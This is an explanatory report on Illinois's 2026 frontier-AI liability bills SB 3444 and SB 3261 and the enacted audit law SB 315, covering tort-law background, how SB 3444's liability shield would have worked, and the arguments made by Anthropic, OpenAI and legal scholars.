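# Anthropic's opposition to Illinois SB 3444 and its support for the audits in SB 3261

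## The two Illinois bills and the law they would have changed

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would have freed developers of the most powerful AI models from most liability for catastrophes, provided they had published certain safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill. Anthropic came out against it in mid-April 2026 and supported a different bill, Senate Bill 3261, as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. SB 3261 would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to an outside audit every year. Neither bill became law, but in July Illinois enacted a third bill, SB 315, which includes a yearly audit.

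### How an injured person can sue today

SB 3444 would have taken away an existing remedy. In the United States, a person injured by a product, a service or somebody's carelessness can usually sue for compensation under tort law, which judges have built up case by case and legislatures can change. Each state has its own version. The broadest ground for such a suit is negligence, meaning failure to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that the duty to take reasonable care already applies to AI developers, even without a contract. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, bystanders as well as customers.

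To decide whether a company took reasonable care, courts look at earlier cases, expert opinion and what the rest of the industry does. Ignoring safety practices that competitors follow weakens a company's defence, and violating a safety statute weakens it further, because courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Complying with regulation helps a company less, because courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care, unless the legislature has provided otherwise. A statute that imposes safety duties on AI developers can therefore strengthen later negligence suits against them, even if it creates no new right to sue.

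Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because it means consciously disregarding a serious risk, so the plaintiff has to show what people inside the company knew. Suppose a developer releases a model without testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, when a careful developer would have run the test. That may well be negligent. To prove recklessness, the plaintiff would need evidence that the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway. SB 3444 would have protected developers from suits over negligence but not over recklessness.

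Strict liability, at the other end, makes a defendant pay whether or not it was at fault. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a person struck by rubble from nearby blasting or bitten by a neighbour's pet tiger can recover even if the defendant took precautions. Courts reserve this rule for activities they consider abnormally dangerous. They weigh the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Training a frontier AI model could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the potential harm is large. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to extend the rule to new activities, and typically do not apply it to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left the manufacturer's possession.

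Product liability is a separate route. Some of its rules are strict and others resemble negligence, and the mixture varies by state. It applies only if an AI model is a "product", and courts have mostly treated software as a service. In 2025, however, a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe the ruling as narrow, with the app counting as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in its design, and not from the ideas or expressions in it. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones in January 2026, so no appeal court will decide the question in *Garcia*.

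Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. No state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. The article also defends negligence against the many scholars who want a stricter standard, mainly because powerful models benefit people other than the developer and its customers. A developer that has to pay for every harm, but cannot collect on those wider benefits, may hold back useful models or features. The case for stricter rules rests partly on the difficulty of proving carelessness from outside the company. Ramakrishnan accepts that this is difficult and proposes letting juries infer negligence from a model's plainly flawed behaviour. This debate is about whether developers should face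 negligence or something stricter, whereas SB 3444 would have made the law more lenient.

Even a plaintiff who can show carelessness must prove that it caused the injury, which is hardest when somebody else misused the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a powerful system without checking how criminals might use it or installing reasonable safeguards. Within months, someone uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The worm's author is obviously to blame, but whether the developer is also liable depends largely on foreseeability. If the developer could not have foreseen the misuse, courts now tend to treat it as an "intervening cause", which ends the developer's responsibility.

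AI companies may struggle to argue that they could not foresee misuse, because they have warned about it for years. At an Illinois Senate hearing on 9 April 2026, Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, testified that at least three leading developers had disclosed that their models might meaningfully help novices trying to build biological weapons, as Cutinello (2026) reported in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*. Such disclosures would help a plaintiff, which gives companies a reason to look less hard for dangers or publish less about them. Ramakrishnan counts this among the faults of relying on lawsuits alone. Foreseeable misuse also does not always make a company liable. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from suits over entirely foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability undesirable or too difficult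 to administer. States have differed widely on guns and could differ as widely on AI.

Pending lawsuits will resolve only some of this. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (Ayanian, 2026) describes three suits against OpenAI. In two, parents blame ChatGPT for a child's suicide, and the third concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. The plaintiffs plead both negligence and strict product liability, and Ayanian expects the negligence claims to depend on causation. These cases concern conversations with individual users, whereas SB 3444 dealt with disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in property damage, for which there is very little precedent.

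Tort law might also accomplish little after such a disaster, because judges sometimes limit liability when the sums become enormous, and a company can pay no more than it has. If a $10 billion judgment would bankrupt a firm, the threat of a $50 billion one adds little deterrence. Van der Merwe and colleagues, and Ramakrishnan in a later article, therefore favor rules that apply before harm occurs, with lawsuits as a supplement. The weakness of tort law in a catastrophe is a much better argument for safety regulation than for removing liability.

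Illinois lawmakers were also considering a bill that took the opposite approach. Sen. Rachel Ventura's SB 3502, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), set out rules for product liability suits against AI developers over defective design and inadequate warnings. At the April hearing, a representative of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, objected to treating AI as a product at all. She argued that the technology keeps changing in response to what users type, and that liability for the ideas it produces would violate the First Amendment.

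### What counts as a frontier model

Both bills concerned "frontier models", the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, and identified them mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. The threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, over the whole of training. The number comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The law firm McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* that the order made models of that size subject to federal reporting. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the number.

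The two definitions differ slightly. SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, has no such rule, but it also covers any model whose computing cost exceeds $100 million. An expensive model below 10^26 operations could therefore have been covered by the shield in SB 3444 without being a frontier model under SB 3261. The heavier duties in SB 3261 applied only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates has at least $500 million in annual revenue.

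The number of models above the threshold is uncertain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models exceeded it as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. All three date from 2025. The list probably misses newer models, since developers seldom publish how much computation they used. Another weakness of a fixed threshold is that better methods can make a smaller model equally dangerous. California Governor Gavin Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The findings in SB 3261 also acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation.

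### The template from California and New York

Illinois had precedents in California and New York. Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter successor to the vetoed bill, in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, while RAISE generally allows 72 hours. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the state attorney general can enforce these laws, because neither gives individuals the right to sue over violations (a private right of action).

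SB 3261 used this template and added a yearly audit and protections for children. SB 3444 made publishing similar documents a condition for escaping liability, whereas California and New York had made publication mandatory.

### The people and companies involved

Sen. Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, sponsored SB 3444 and chaired the subcommittee that heard both bills. Cutinello describes SB 3444 as an initiative of OpenAI. In May, Cunningham also led a package of eight AI bills that included SB 315, and he later became one of that bill's chief co-sponsors. He explained that Washington was doing very little and that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*.

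Sen. Mary Edly-Allen, also a Democrat, sponsored SB 3261. On the same day, she filed SB 3312, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which covered catastrophic risk but had no child-safety plan. She later sponsored SB 315, which took over that title. The Secure AI Project, the advocacy group Wisor testified for in April, helped shape SB 315.

Anthropic and OpenAI both lobbied over legislation that could apply to them, and both ended up supporting SB 315, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the bill and said at the ceremony that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation.

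### How the bills moved

A new bill in the Illinois Senate goes first to the Assignments Committee, which decides where to send it. Both bills went to the Executive Committee and then to its subcommittee on AI and social media. A bill must advance by a deadline, which the Senate can extend. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the official record of the bill, lists four successive deadlines for SB 3444. When the last one passed on 22 May, the bill went back to Assignments. This "re-referral" ordinarily means a bill has stalled, although the Senate can still bring it back. FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) shows that SB 3261 had reached the same final deadline. It did not pass either.

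SB 3261 had more visible support than SB 3444. By mid-April it had eleven co-sponsors, one of them a Republican, while the official record for SB 3444 lists none. Senators can co-sponsor a bill with little effort or risk, so this is weak evidence of how a vote would have gone, but it suggests that few senators openly supported the shield.

The audit requirement reached the governor in SB 315, a bill dating from January 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement* records that the bill originally made only technical changes to a law on predatory lending. It cleared committee and a second reading in March 2025 and then stalled, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Senate revived it on 7 May 2026, and Edly-Allen then filed an amendment that replaced the whole text. Legislators call a bill used this way a vehicle.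 Using one saves time because the old bill has already completed some of the required steps, and the session had less than a month left.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 February | Edly-Allen files SB 3261 |
| 4 February | Cunningham files SB 3444 |
| 9 April | A Senate subcommittee hears testimony on both bills |
| Week of 13 April | Anthropic announces its opposition to SB 3444 |
| 7 May | The Senate revives SB 315 |
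| 11 May | Edly-Allen files the amendment that turns SB 315 into an AI bill |
| 13 May | The Executive Committee approves the amendment 13–0; Anthropic testifies in support |
| 21 May | The Senate passes SB 315, 52–5 |
| 22 May | SB 3444 goes back to the Assignments Committee |
| 27 May | The House passes SB 315, 110–0 |
| 26 June | The General Assembly sends SB 315 to the governor |
| 6 July | Pritzker signs SB 315 into law |

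## How SB 3444 would have limited liability

The central rule of SB 3444, in section 10, is that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published two safety documents. The rest of the Illinois General Assembly's six-page text defines the terms, describes the documents and gives developers several other ways to qualify for this protection. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, quotes an April email in which Sen. Cunningham, who filed the bill in February, called it "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include "sweeping liability relief". But the Illinois General Assembly's record lists no amendment, so the version he filed is the only one.

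### What counted as a critical harm

Section 5 defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled" in one of two ways.

One route is the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This route applies even if a human does all the physical work, so it clearly covers a terrorist who makes a nerve agent with a chatbot's help. It does not cover a bomber who uses conventional explosives, even one who had the same help and killed more people.

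The other route is conduct with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a human committed it. The crime must require intent, recklessness or negligence, and soliciting or aiding such a crime also counts. This would cover an AI agent that broke into a power company's network unprompted and caused a deadly blackout, but not a gang that directed the attack itself and used a model as a tool.

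Courts would have had to decide how much human involvement is "meaningful". For example, a criminal might choose the target and type one instruction, and an agent might then spend two days breaking into banks without further help. If a court found no meaningful human intervention, the developer could claim the shield, and that claim would be stronger the more autonomous the model was.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same definition of critical harm, with the same thresholds and the same two routes. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an archived copy of the text the legislature passed that year, prohibits developers from releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A broad definition therefore protects the public in New York, but would have protected developers in Illinois. The Illinois definition is broader in that it includes crimes of ordinary negligence,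 while New York's requires gross negligence. It may also be narrower, because New York counts damage to rights in "money or property" and Illinois counts only damage to rights in property. A court would have had to decide whether emptying bank accounts qualifies.

Section 5 also does not define "serious injury" or specify whether the 100 victims must come from a single event. These gaps would have mattered to every plaintiff, because one family's right to sue would have depended on how many other people the disaster hurt. In court, the developer would have argued that the disaster was large and the victims that it was smaller, the reverse of their usual positions. Victims could hardly have disputed the model's role, since they would have needed to prove that it contributed to their injuries to win.

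### Negligent but not reckless

Under Section 10(a), a developer would have lost the liability shield only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The section covers liability in general, so it would have blocked strict product liability claims as well as negligence claims. Developers are unlikely to cause such harm intentionally, so most cases would have depended on recklessness, which the bill does not define.

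A court would probably have looked to other Illinois statutes for a definition. *720 ILCS 5/4-6*, part of the criminal code, says a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that departs grossly from reasonable care. Under *720 ILCS 5/4-7*, a negligent person fails to be aware of such a risk. Negligence in a civil suit is broader still. The court could also have used "willful and wanton conduct", a standard that Illinois applies in some suits against local governments. *745 ILCS 10/1-210* defines it as conduct that shows an intention to cause harm or "utter indifference to or conscious disregard for" the safety of others.

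That standard can be very hard to meet, as the Illinois Supreme Court's decision in *Barr v. Cunningham* (2017) shows. During a floor hockey game in a class taught by Cunningham (a gym teacher, not the senator), a ball hit a 15-year-old boy in the eye and left his pupil permanently dilated. She had not told the students to wear the safety goggles in the equipment closet. The court held that the boy's claim was too weak to go to a jury because the teacher had supplied plastic sticks and soft balls and had enforced rules against rough play. These precautions may have been insufficient, but they showed that she had thought about safety and had not consciously disregarded it.

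By the same reasoning, following a published safety protocol, which SB 3444 made a condition of the liability shield, would also have been evidence that the developer took some precautions and so was not reckless. A company that tested its model for biological risks, but did so carelessly, could have cited the tests as evidence of precaution.

*Barr* might not have helped every developer. It concerned a different statute, and the court relied partly on the absence of any earlier injury or known danger. The justices contrasted it with *Murray v. Chicago Youth Center*, in which a student injured his spinal cord on a mini-trampoline. The danger was well known, trained spotters were not always present, and the programme had followed none of the sport's safety guidelines, so the question of willful and wanton conduct had to go to trial. AI developers who have warned that their models might help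 people build biological weapons also knew of the danger, but a plaintiff would still have had to show that their precautions fell far short of what that knowledge called for.

The word "cause" could have narrowed the exception for recklessness further. Critical harm includes disasters that a model "caused or materially enabled", but section 10(a) denies the shield only to developers that recklessly *caused* them. A developer whose model had helped a terrorist could have argued that it had, at worst, recklessly enabled the attack rather than caused it. Judges might well have rejected this argument, because in tort law an injury can have more than one cause, but the wording gives it some support. The bill also has no rule on who must prove recklessness or its absence. In *Barr*, the injured student had the burden of proof.

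### The two documents

To qualify in the ordinary way, a developer needed a safety protocol and a transparency report, both on its website. Section 15 lists what the protocol must cover:

- how the developer tests for foreseeable critical harms;
- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous models, and what it may do when a model reaches one;
- its mitigations and how it judges whether they work;
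- whether and how it uses third parties to assess risks;
- its cybersecurity, including protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- how it will monitor a model it has deployed and respond to critical harm;
- how it decides that a model presents new risks and needs further assessment.

A "high-level summary" of each is enough. Under section 20, the transparency report names the model, summarises the results of the developer's assessments and describes the steps the developer took to address any risks it found.

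Neither document would have had to meet a minimum safety standard. The developer would have chosen its own thresholds, and a statement that it used no third parties would have satisfied the protocol's item on third parties. New York's 2025 text, by contrast, required developers to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under SB 3444, a developer with a weak protocol could have kept its liability protection as long as the protocol covered the seven subjects and the developer followed it.

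Developers could also redact both documents to protect model security, trade secrets and proprietary information. AGORA's New York text allows redactions too, but the developer must keep an unredacted copy of its protocol and give state officials access on request, with only the redactions that federal law requires. SB 3444 gave Illinois officials no similar right.

To qualify for the liability limit, a developer had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. The protocol had to describe monitoring after release, but it is fairly clear from the text that a company that abandoned this monitoring a week after release would still have met the condition. Victims could, however, have used the lapse as evidence of recklessness. It is less clear whether the protocol had to be online before release, because "prior to the release" may limit only the word "adhered". The timing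 for the transparency report is explicit, as the developer had to publish it when it released the model.

No official would have checked any of this in advance, and Munis noted that the bill had no enforcement measure. A developer that broke its protocol could have lost the shield, but that would have mattered only if a disaster occurred, victims sued and a court examined the company's conduct. Developers that published nothing would have remained under ordinary tort law.

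### One developer and three disasters

Suppose a developer publishes both documents and follows its protocol, but designs its tests carelessly and fails to discover that its model can help people make nerve agents and break into computer networks. The developer is negligent because a careful company would have discovered this, but it is not reckless because it did not know. The table applies SB 3444 to three disasters that might follow.

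| Disaster | Large enough? | By a listed route? | Does the shield apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker makes a nerve agent with the model's help and kills 150 people | Yes | Yes, a chemical weapon | Yes |
| The same attack kills 60 people | No | Yes, a chemical weapon | No |
| Hackers direct the model in a cyberattack that does $2 billion in property damage | Yes | No, people ran the attack | No |

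All three results follow clearly from the bill's text, provided that the smaller attack kills or seriously injures fewer than 100 people in total and causes less than $1 billion in property damage. The families of the 60 and the victims of the cyberattack could sue the developer for negligence. They might still lose if they couldn't prove foreseeability or causation, but the families of the 150 would lose even if they proved both.

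The larger nerve-agent attack would therefore have cost the developer less than the smaller one. If courts valued each death at $5 million, a developer found negligent would owe $300 million for 60 deaths and $495 million for 99, but nothing for 100. A company cannot know in advance whether an attack will reach the threshold, so some threat of liability for weapons would have remained, though it would have been weakest for the attacks that kill the most people.

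The cyberattack result depends on people having run the attack. If an AI agent had carried it out alone, the $2 billion loss would probably have been a critical harm and the developer would have been immune. Victims might have had no human attacker to sue. They could still have sued a business that deployed the agent carelessly, since the bill protected only developers.

### Other ways to qualify

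Under a waiver at the end of Section 10(a), a developer needs neither document if it "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a manner "substantially similar to this Act". PPC Land describes this carve-out as especially useful for incremental updates. The word "reasonably" would let courts deny the waiver to a developer that should have foreseen a difference. But the new model is compared with the older one, not with a safety standard, so an update to a dangerous model would qualify if it was about as dangerous as its predecessor. The waiver mentions only evaluating the older model, so a court would also have had to decide whether the developer must have published anything about it.

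Under section 10(b), a developer that had produced a similar safety protocol could instead be "deemed to have complied" by accepting certain European Union requirements or by making a testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had proposed the same two options to California. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer to Governor Newsom, asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they took either step. In California this would have been a way to satisfy safety regulation, whereas in Illinois it would have brought immunity from lawsuits. OpenAI disavowed the liability shield in May 2026, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

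The European option refers to requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which provides for voluntary codes of practice. The EU published such a code in July 2025, with a chapter on safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the safety chapter only. If signing was enough to meet this option, most of the leading American developers had already met it before Cunningham filed his bill.

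But SB 3444 required a developer to agree "to be bound", and a court might have doubted that signing the code was enough. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a signatory may withdraw at any time, and regulators will not necessarily find a breach if it does not implement every commitment immediately. "Requirements" could also refer only to the common rules that Article 56 lets the Commission impose by law if a code is late or inadequate. But the Commission has approved the code, so that reading would have left the Illinois clause with little or nothing to refer to. The clause also depended on the developer agreeing to the requirements and did not expressly require the developer to meet them.

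The federal option required an agreement that gave an agency access to the developer's models for research and evaluation, facilitated evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let the government release information about its evaluations of models already on the market. The developer had to certify to the Illinois attorney general that it had such an agreement. Several companies had roughly similar agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates models before release. Whether these agreements would have qualified depends partly on their terms for publishing results. Section 10(b) did not require a model to pass any test, so the results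 would not have affected whether a developer qualified.

A more serious uncertainty is how much the word "deemed" covers. A developer that took either step would be "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which contains both the publishing requirements and the exception for recklessness. Read literally, the provision could have shielded even a reckless developer if it had a federal agreement. The more natural reading is that "complied" refers to the publishing requirements, so a reckless developer would have stayed liable whatever it had signed. The Illinois General Assembly's synopsis offers some support for that reading by referring to compliance with "these requirements". But the synopsis is not law, and the phrase directly follows a sentence about both recklessness and publication.

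Under Section 25(b), a developer would also have complied with SB 3444 if it complied with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. The obvious candidates were the California and New York laws, which MultiState describes as nearly identical in their definitions and requirements. A large developer has to obey those laws anyway, so it might have gained immunity in Illinois without doing anything more. Illinois courts would first have had to decide whether laws that impose mandatory duties are "substantially similar" to an Act that made publication optional. New York's 2025 text also expressly preserves existing rights to sue.

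### Federal law and what the bill left out

The shield could have been temporary, because under section 25(a) the whole Act would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted a law or regulations with "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. PPC Land notes that the Trump administration had urged Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws. A federal law that only required companies to publish safety documents might have ended the Illinois shield and put developers back under ordinary tort law, unless Congress also gave them its own protection. The bill does not specify how much overlap would have been enough, or whether the shield would still have covered a disaster that happened before the federal law but reached court afterwards.

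SB 3444 did not require outside audits or reports of safety incidents, and it did not protect whistleblowers. It stated no penalties, even for the only act it expressly called a violation, which was making a false or misleading statement, or leaving out a material fact, in the certificate about a federal agreement. New York's 2025 text let the attorney general seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

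The bill also created no insurance requirement or compensation fund. PPC Land contrasts the bill with American law on nuclear accidents, which makes companies strictly liable and backs that liability with industry-funded insurance pools. The pools paid roughly $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Under SB 3444, victims of a critical harm who could not show recklessness would have had to seek compensation from the attacker, any other business at fault, or their own insurance.

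## Why Anthropic opposed SB 3444, and the case made for it

Anthropic said little in public about why it opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, gave Fortune a two-sentence statement, which Munis quotes. He said Anthropic opposed the bill because good transparency legislation has to "ensure public safety and accountability" and should not give companies "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Law professors and policy researchers made most of the detailed arguments against the bill's liability shield. OpenAI defended the bill as a step toward consistent safety rules, then told the Illinois Senate in May that it did not support the shield.

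### Anthropic's statement and its lobbying

WIRED, which broke the news of Anthropic's opposition, also reported that the company had lobbied Cunningham to make major changes to the bill or drop it. Anthropic hoped to use SB 3444 as the starting point for a different bill. This was possible because an amendment in Illinois can replace a bill's entire text, as Edly-Allen's amendment to SB 315 did a month later.

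According to the same reporting, Anthropic believes developers should bear part of the responsibility when their models contribute to widespread harm. That may well be the company's view, but the wording is a journalist's. Fernandez called for accountability without specifying who should pay whom, or under what standard. His statement is consistent with wanting to keep ordinary negligence law, but also with preferring fines from the attorney general to lawsuits by victims.

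Fernandez also treated SB 3444 as transparency legislation. That description has some basis, since the Illinois General Assembly text puts the bill's liability rule in a section titled "Frontier model transparency". Anthropic objected to the liability protection that companies would have received in return for publishing safety documents. It did not object to publishing the documents, which SB 3261 would have required of large developers.

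It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's opposition mattered. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project had already told WIRED the bill had a slim chance of passing, and experts told Munis much the same. In the email that played down "sweeping liability relief", which Politico reported on 14 April, Cunningham, the bill's sponsor, added that "Illinois has a long history of holding corporations responsible for negligence" and that this would not change for AI. The bill he had filed was quite unlike that description. Anthropic's lobbying may have prompted the email, or the bad press may have been enough.

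### Whether the shield covered "all liability"

Fernandez's phrase is wrong if taken literally. SB 3444 kept developers liable for harm they caused intentionally or recklessly, and it left ordinary tort law in place for smaller harms and for developers that did not meet its conditions.

The phrase is much closer to the truth for the disasters that the shield did cover. A developer that met the conditions would have escaped both negligence and strict liability claims, leaving victims with only the claims that are hardest to prove. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, gave a better summary than Fernandez's when he described the result to Munis as "near total protection from liability, from these extreme events".

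### How the threat of lawsuits can make developers careful

The argument against the shield is that it would weaken developers' incentive to prevent disasters. A developer pays for its own safety testing and for any delay the testing causes, while most of the harm from a disaster falls on strangers. Liability makes the developer pay for some of that harm, so precautions that protect strangers also save it money. Weil told Politico, in remarks that PPC Land quotes, that developers need the threat of liability "to give them incentive to worry about those risks".

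Suppose, for example, that a $20 million safety test would lower the chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, and that the disaster would do $5 billion of damage. Running the test would prevent an expected $50 million of harm (1 percent of $5 billion), so a careful company would run it. If courts make a negligent developer pay for any disaster that the test would have prevented, skipping the test costs the developer an expected $50 million in damages, which gives it a financial reason to run the test.

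Under the shield, a developer that carelessly skips the test owes no damages, so running the test, costing $20 million, would not save it any. The table compares this with two familiar weaknesses of tort law: some companies cannot pay in full, and some victims cannot prove their case. The last column shows the results for a hypothetical cheaper test that lowers the risk by the same amount.

| Situation | Damages the developer expects to avoid by testing | Worth $20 million? | Worth $10 million? |
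|---|---|---|---|
| Victims can prove their case and the developer can pay in full | $50 million | Yes | Yes |
| The developer can pay only $1.5 billion | $15 million | No | Yes |
| Victims have a one-in-three chance of winning | About $17 million | No | Yes |
| SB 3444's shield applies | Nothing | No | No |

The two middle rows show why van der Merwe and colleagues, and Ramakrishnan, do not want to rely on lawsuits alone. Even without a shield, a developer in either position would skip a $20 million test that is worth running, though it would still buy the cheaper one. Under the shield, the prospect of damages would give it no financial reason to buy either test.

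Another limit is that courts may treat harm from unexpected capabilities as unforeseeable and decline to impose liability, as Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI warned in a statement to the US Senate. Arnold recommended that the law place duties on developers earlier when a harm, such as the disruption of complex financial systems, would be difficult to control or remedy afterwards. Mass deaths are an even clearer case, since compensation cannot undo them.

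The largest developers are probably better able to pay damages than they used to be. Transformer noted in May 2026 that Anthropic was reportedly about to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion, more than OpenAI's. A valuation is not money available to pay victims, but a company of that size could probably survive a judgment of several billion dollars. Inability to pay is still a problem for smaller developers and for the very worst disasters, such as an engineered pandemic.

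SB 3444 might also have discouraged developers from looking for dangers. A developer that tests carelessly is at fault under negligence law. Under a recklessness standard, however, a developer that tested thoroughly and found a danger would have faced a greater risk of liability than one that tested badly and found nothing, because only the first would have known of the danger. It could have protected itself by fixing the problem, but a fix might be expensive or delay a release. A company that wanted to avoid choosing between the fix and the liability risk would have had a reason to keep its tests shallow, provided they matched what its protocol promised.

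The critics' argument has a weakness that the coverage mostly left out. SB 3444 would have changed the law of one state, with about 4 percent of the country's population. Courts usually apply the tort law of the state most closely connected to the injury, so victims elsewhere could generally still have sued for negligence under their own states' laws. Developers also have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their reputation and the regulation that would surely follow. On its own, the Illinois shield would probably have had very little effect on a national developer's safety budget. It would have mattered much more if other states had copied it, and OpenAI was asking states to adopt matching rules.

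### Why published plans and insurance do not easily replace lawsuits

SB 3444 would have given developers immunity in exchange for making information public. Published safety plans have some value because customers can compare them and journalists can notice when a company quietly weakens its own. But a reader who finds a weak plan cannot make the developer improve it, and SB 3444 set no minimum standard. Elena Gurevich, an AI and intellectual property lawyer, wrote that the bill reduced liability to "compliance rituals", according to PPC Land. Gurevich also argued that the bill left nobody clearly responsible because it defined an AI model as a "component" of a system. That objection is weaker because the bill separately defines the developer as whoever trained the model or started its training.

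By contrast, SB 3261's findings state an intent to create more transparency but add that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". SB 3444 nearly reversed that principle, because its liability shield applied only to disasters above a certain size.

Safety plans are also more useful when victims can sue. A plaintiff in a negligence case could use the developer's protocol to show which precautions the company thought necessary, then compare them with what it did. Under SB 3444's liability shield, the protocol would mostly have helped the defence.

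Anat Lior, an assistant professor of law at Drexel University who studies AI liability, objected to the recklessness standard. Lior told Munis that the standard is not common for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, where fault typically does not matter, and that the bill set the bar "very low". The comparison assumes that courts would treat AI development as abnormally dangerous, which is still in dispute. The criticism holds even if they would not, because the bill's standard was also weaker than ordinary negligence. Lior also said it would be very hard to prove that somebody did something intentionally with AI, but this point applies less directly because proof of recklessness would have been enough to defeat the shield.

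Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), a post on the Illinois politics site Capitol Fax, quotes the remark from Transformer. Bullock suggested to Politico that lawmakers could instead require AI companies to carry insurance, which would push insurers to work out how large the risks are. An insurer with billions of dollars at stake might inspect a developer more closely than anyone reading its website would. SB 3444 would have discouraged such insurance, because a company that expects to owe nothing has little reason to buy it.

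But insurers may not want the business. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of standard policy terms that exclude AI, and attributes part of the problem to missing data on the frequency and size of AI losses. It recommends first creating a federal database of AI incidents. Congress would then introduce, in stages, a layered scheme prepared in advance and modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. A database would help insurers price ordinary failures, but it would help much less with disasters on the scale SB 3444 addresses, because there is almost no record of them.

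Weil was also wary of copying the nuclear law directly. He told Politico that scientists have a reasonably clear idea of which rules prevent nuclear accidents, but they have no comparable agreement about AI. If the government covered the most extreme losses without regulating AI as it does nuclear power, he said, that would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". Weil has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability, so he is not a neutral observer. But his objection applies even more strongly to SB 3444, which had neither nuclear-style regulation nor a fund for victims.

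### OpenAI's case for the bill

OpenAI presented SB 3444 as a safety measure. Spokesperson Jamie Radice told WIRED that the company supported approaches like it because they focus on "reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" while still letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team testified for the bill and argued for a federal framework, warning that a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" could cause friction without doing much for safety. Niedermeyer said state laws can be effective if they "reinforce a path toward harmonization with federal systems".

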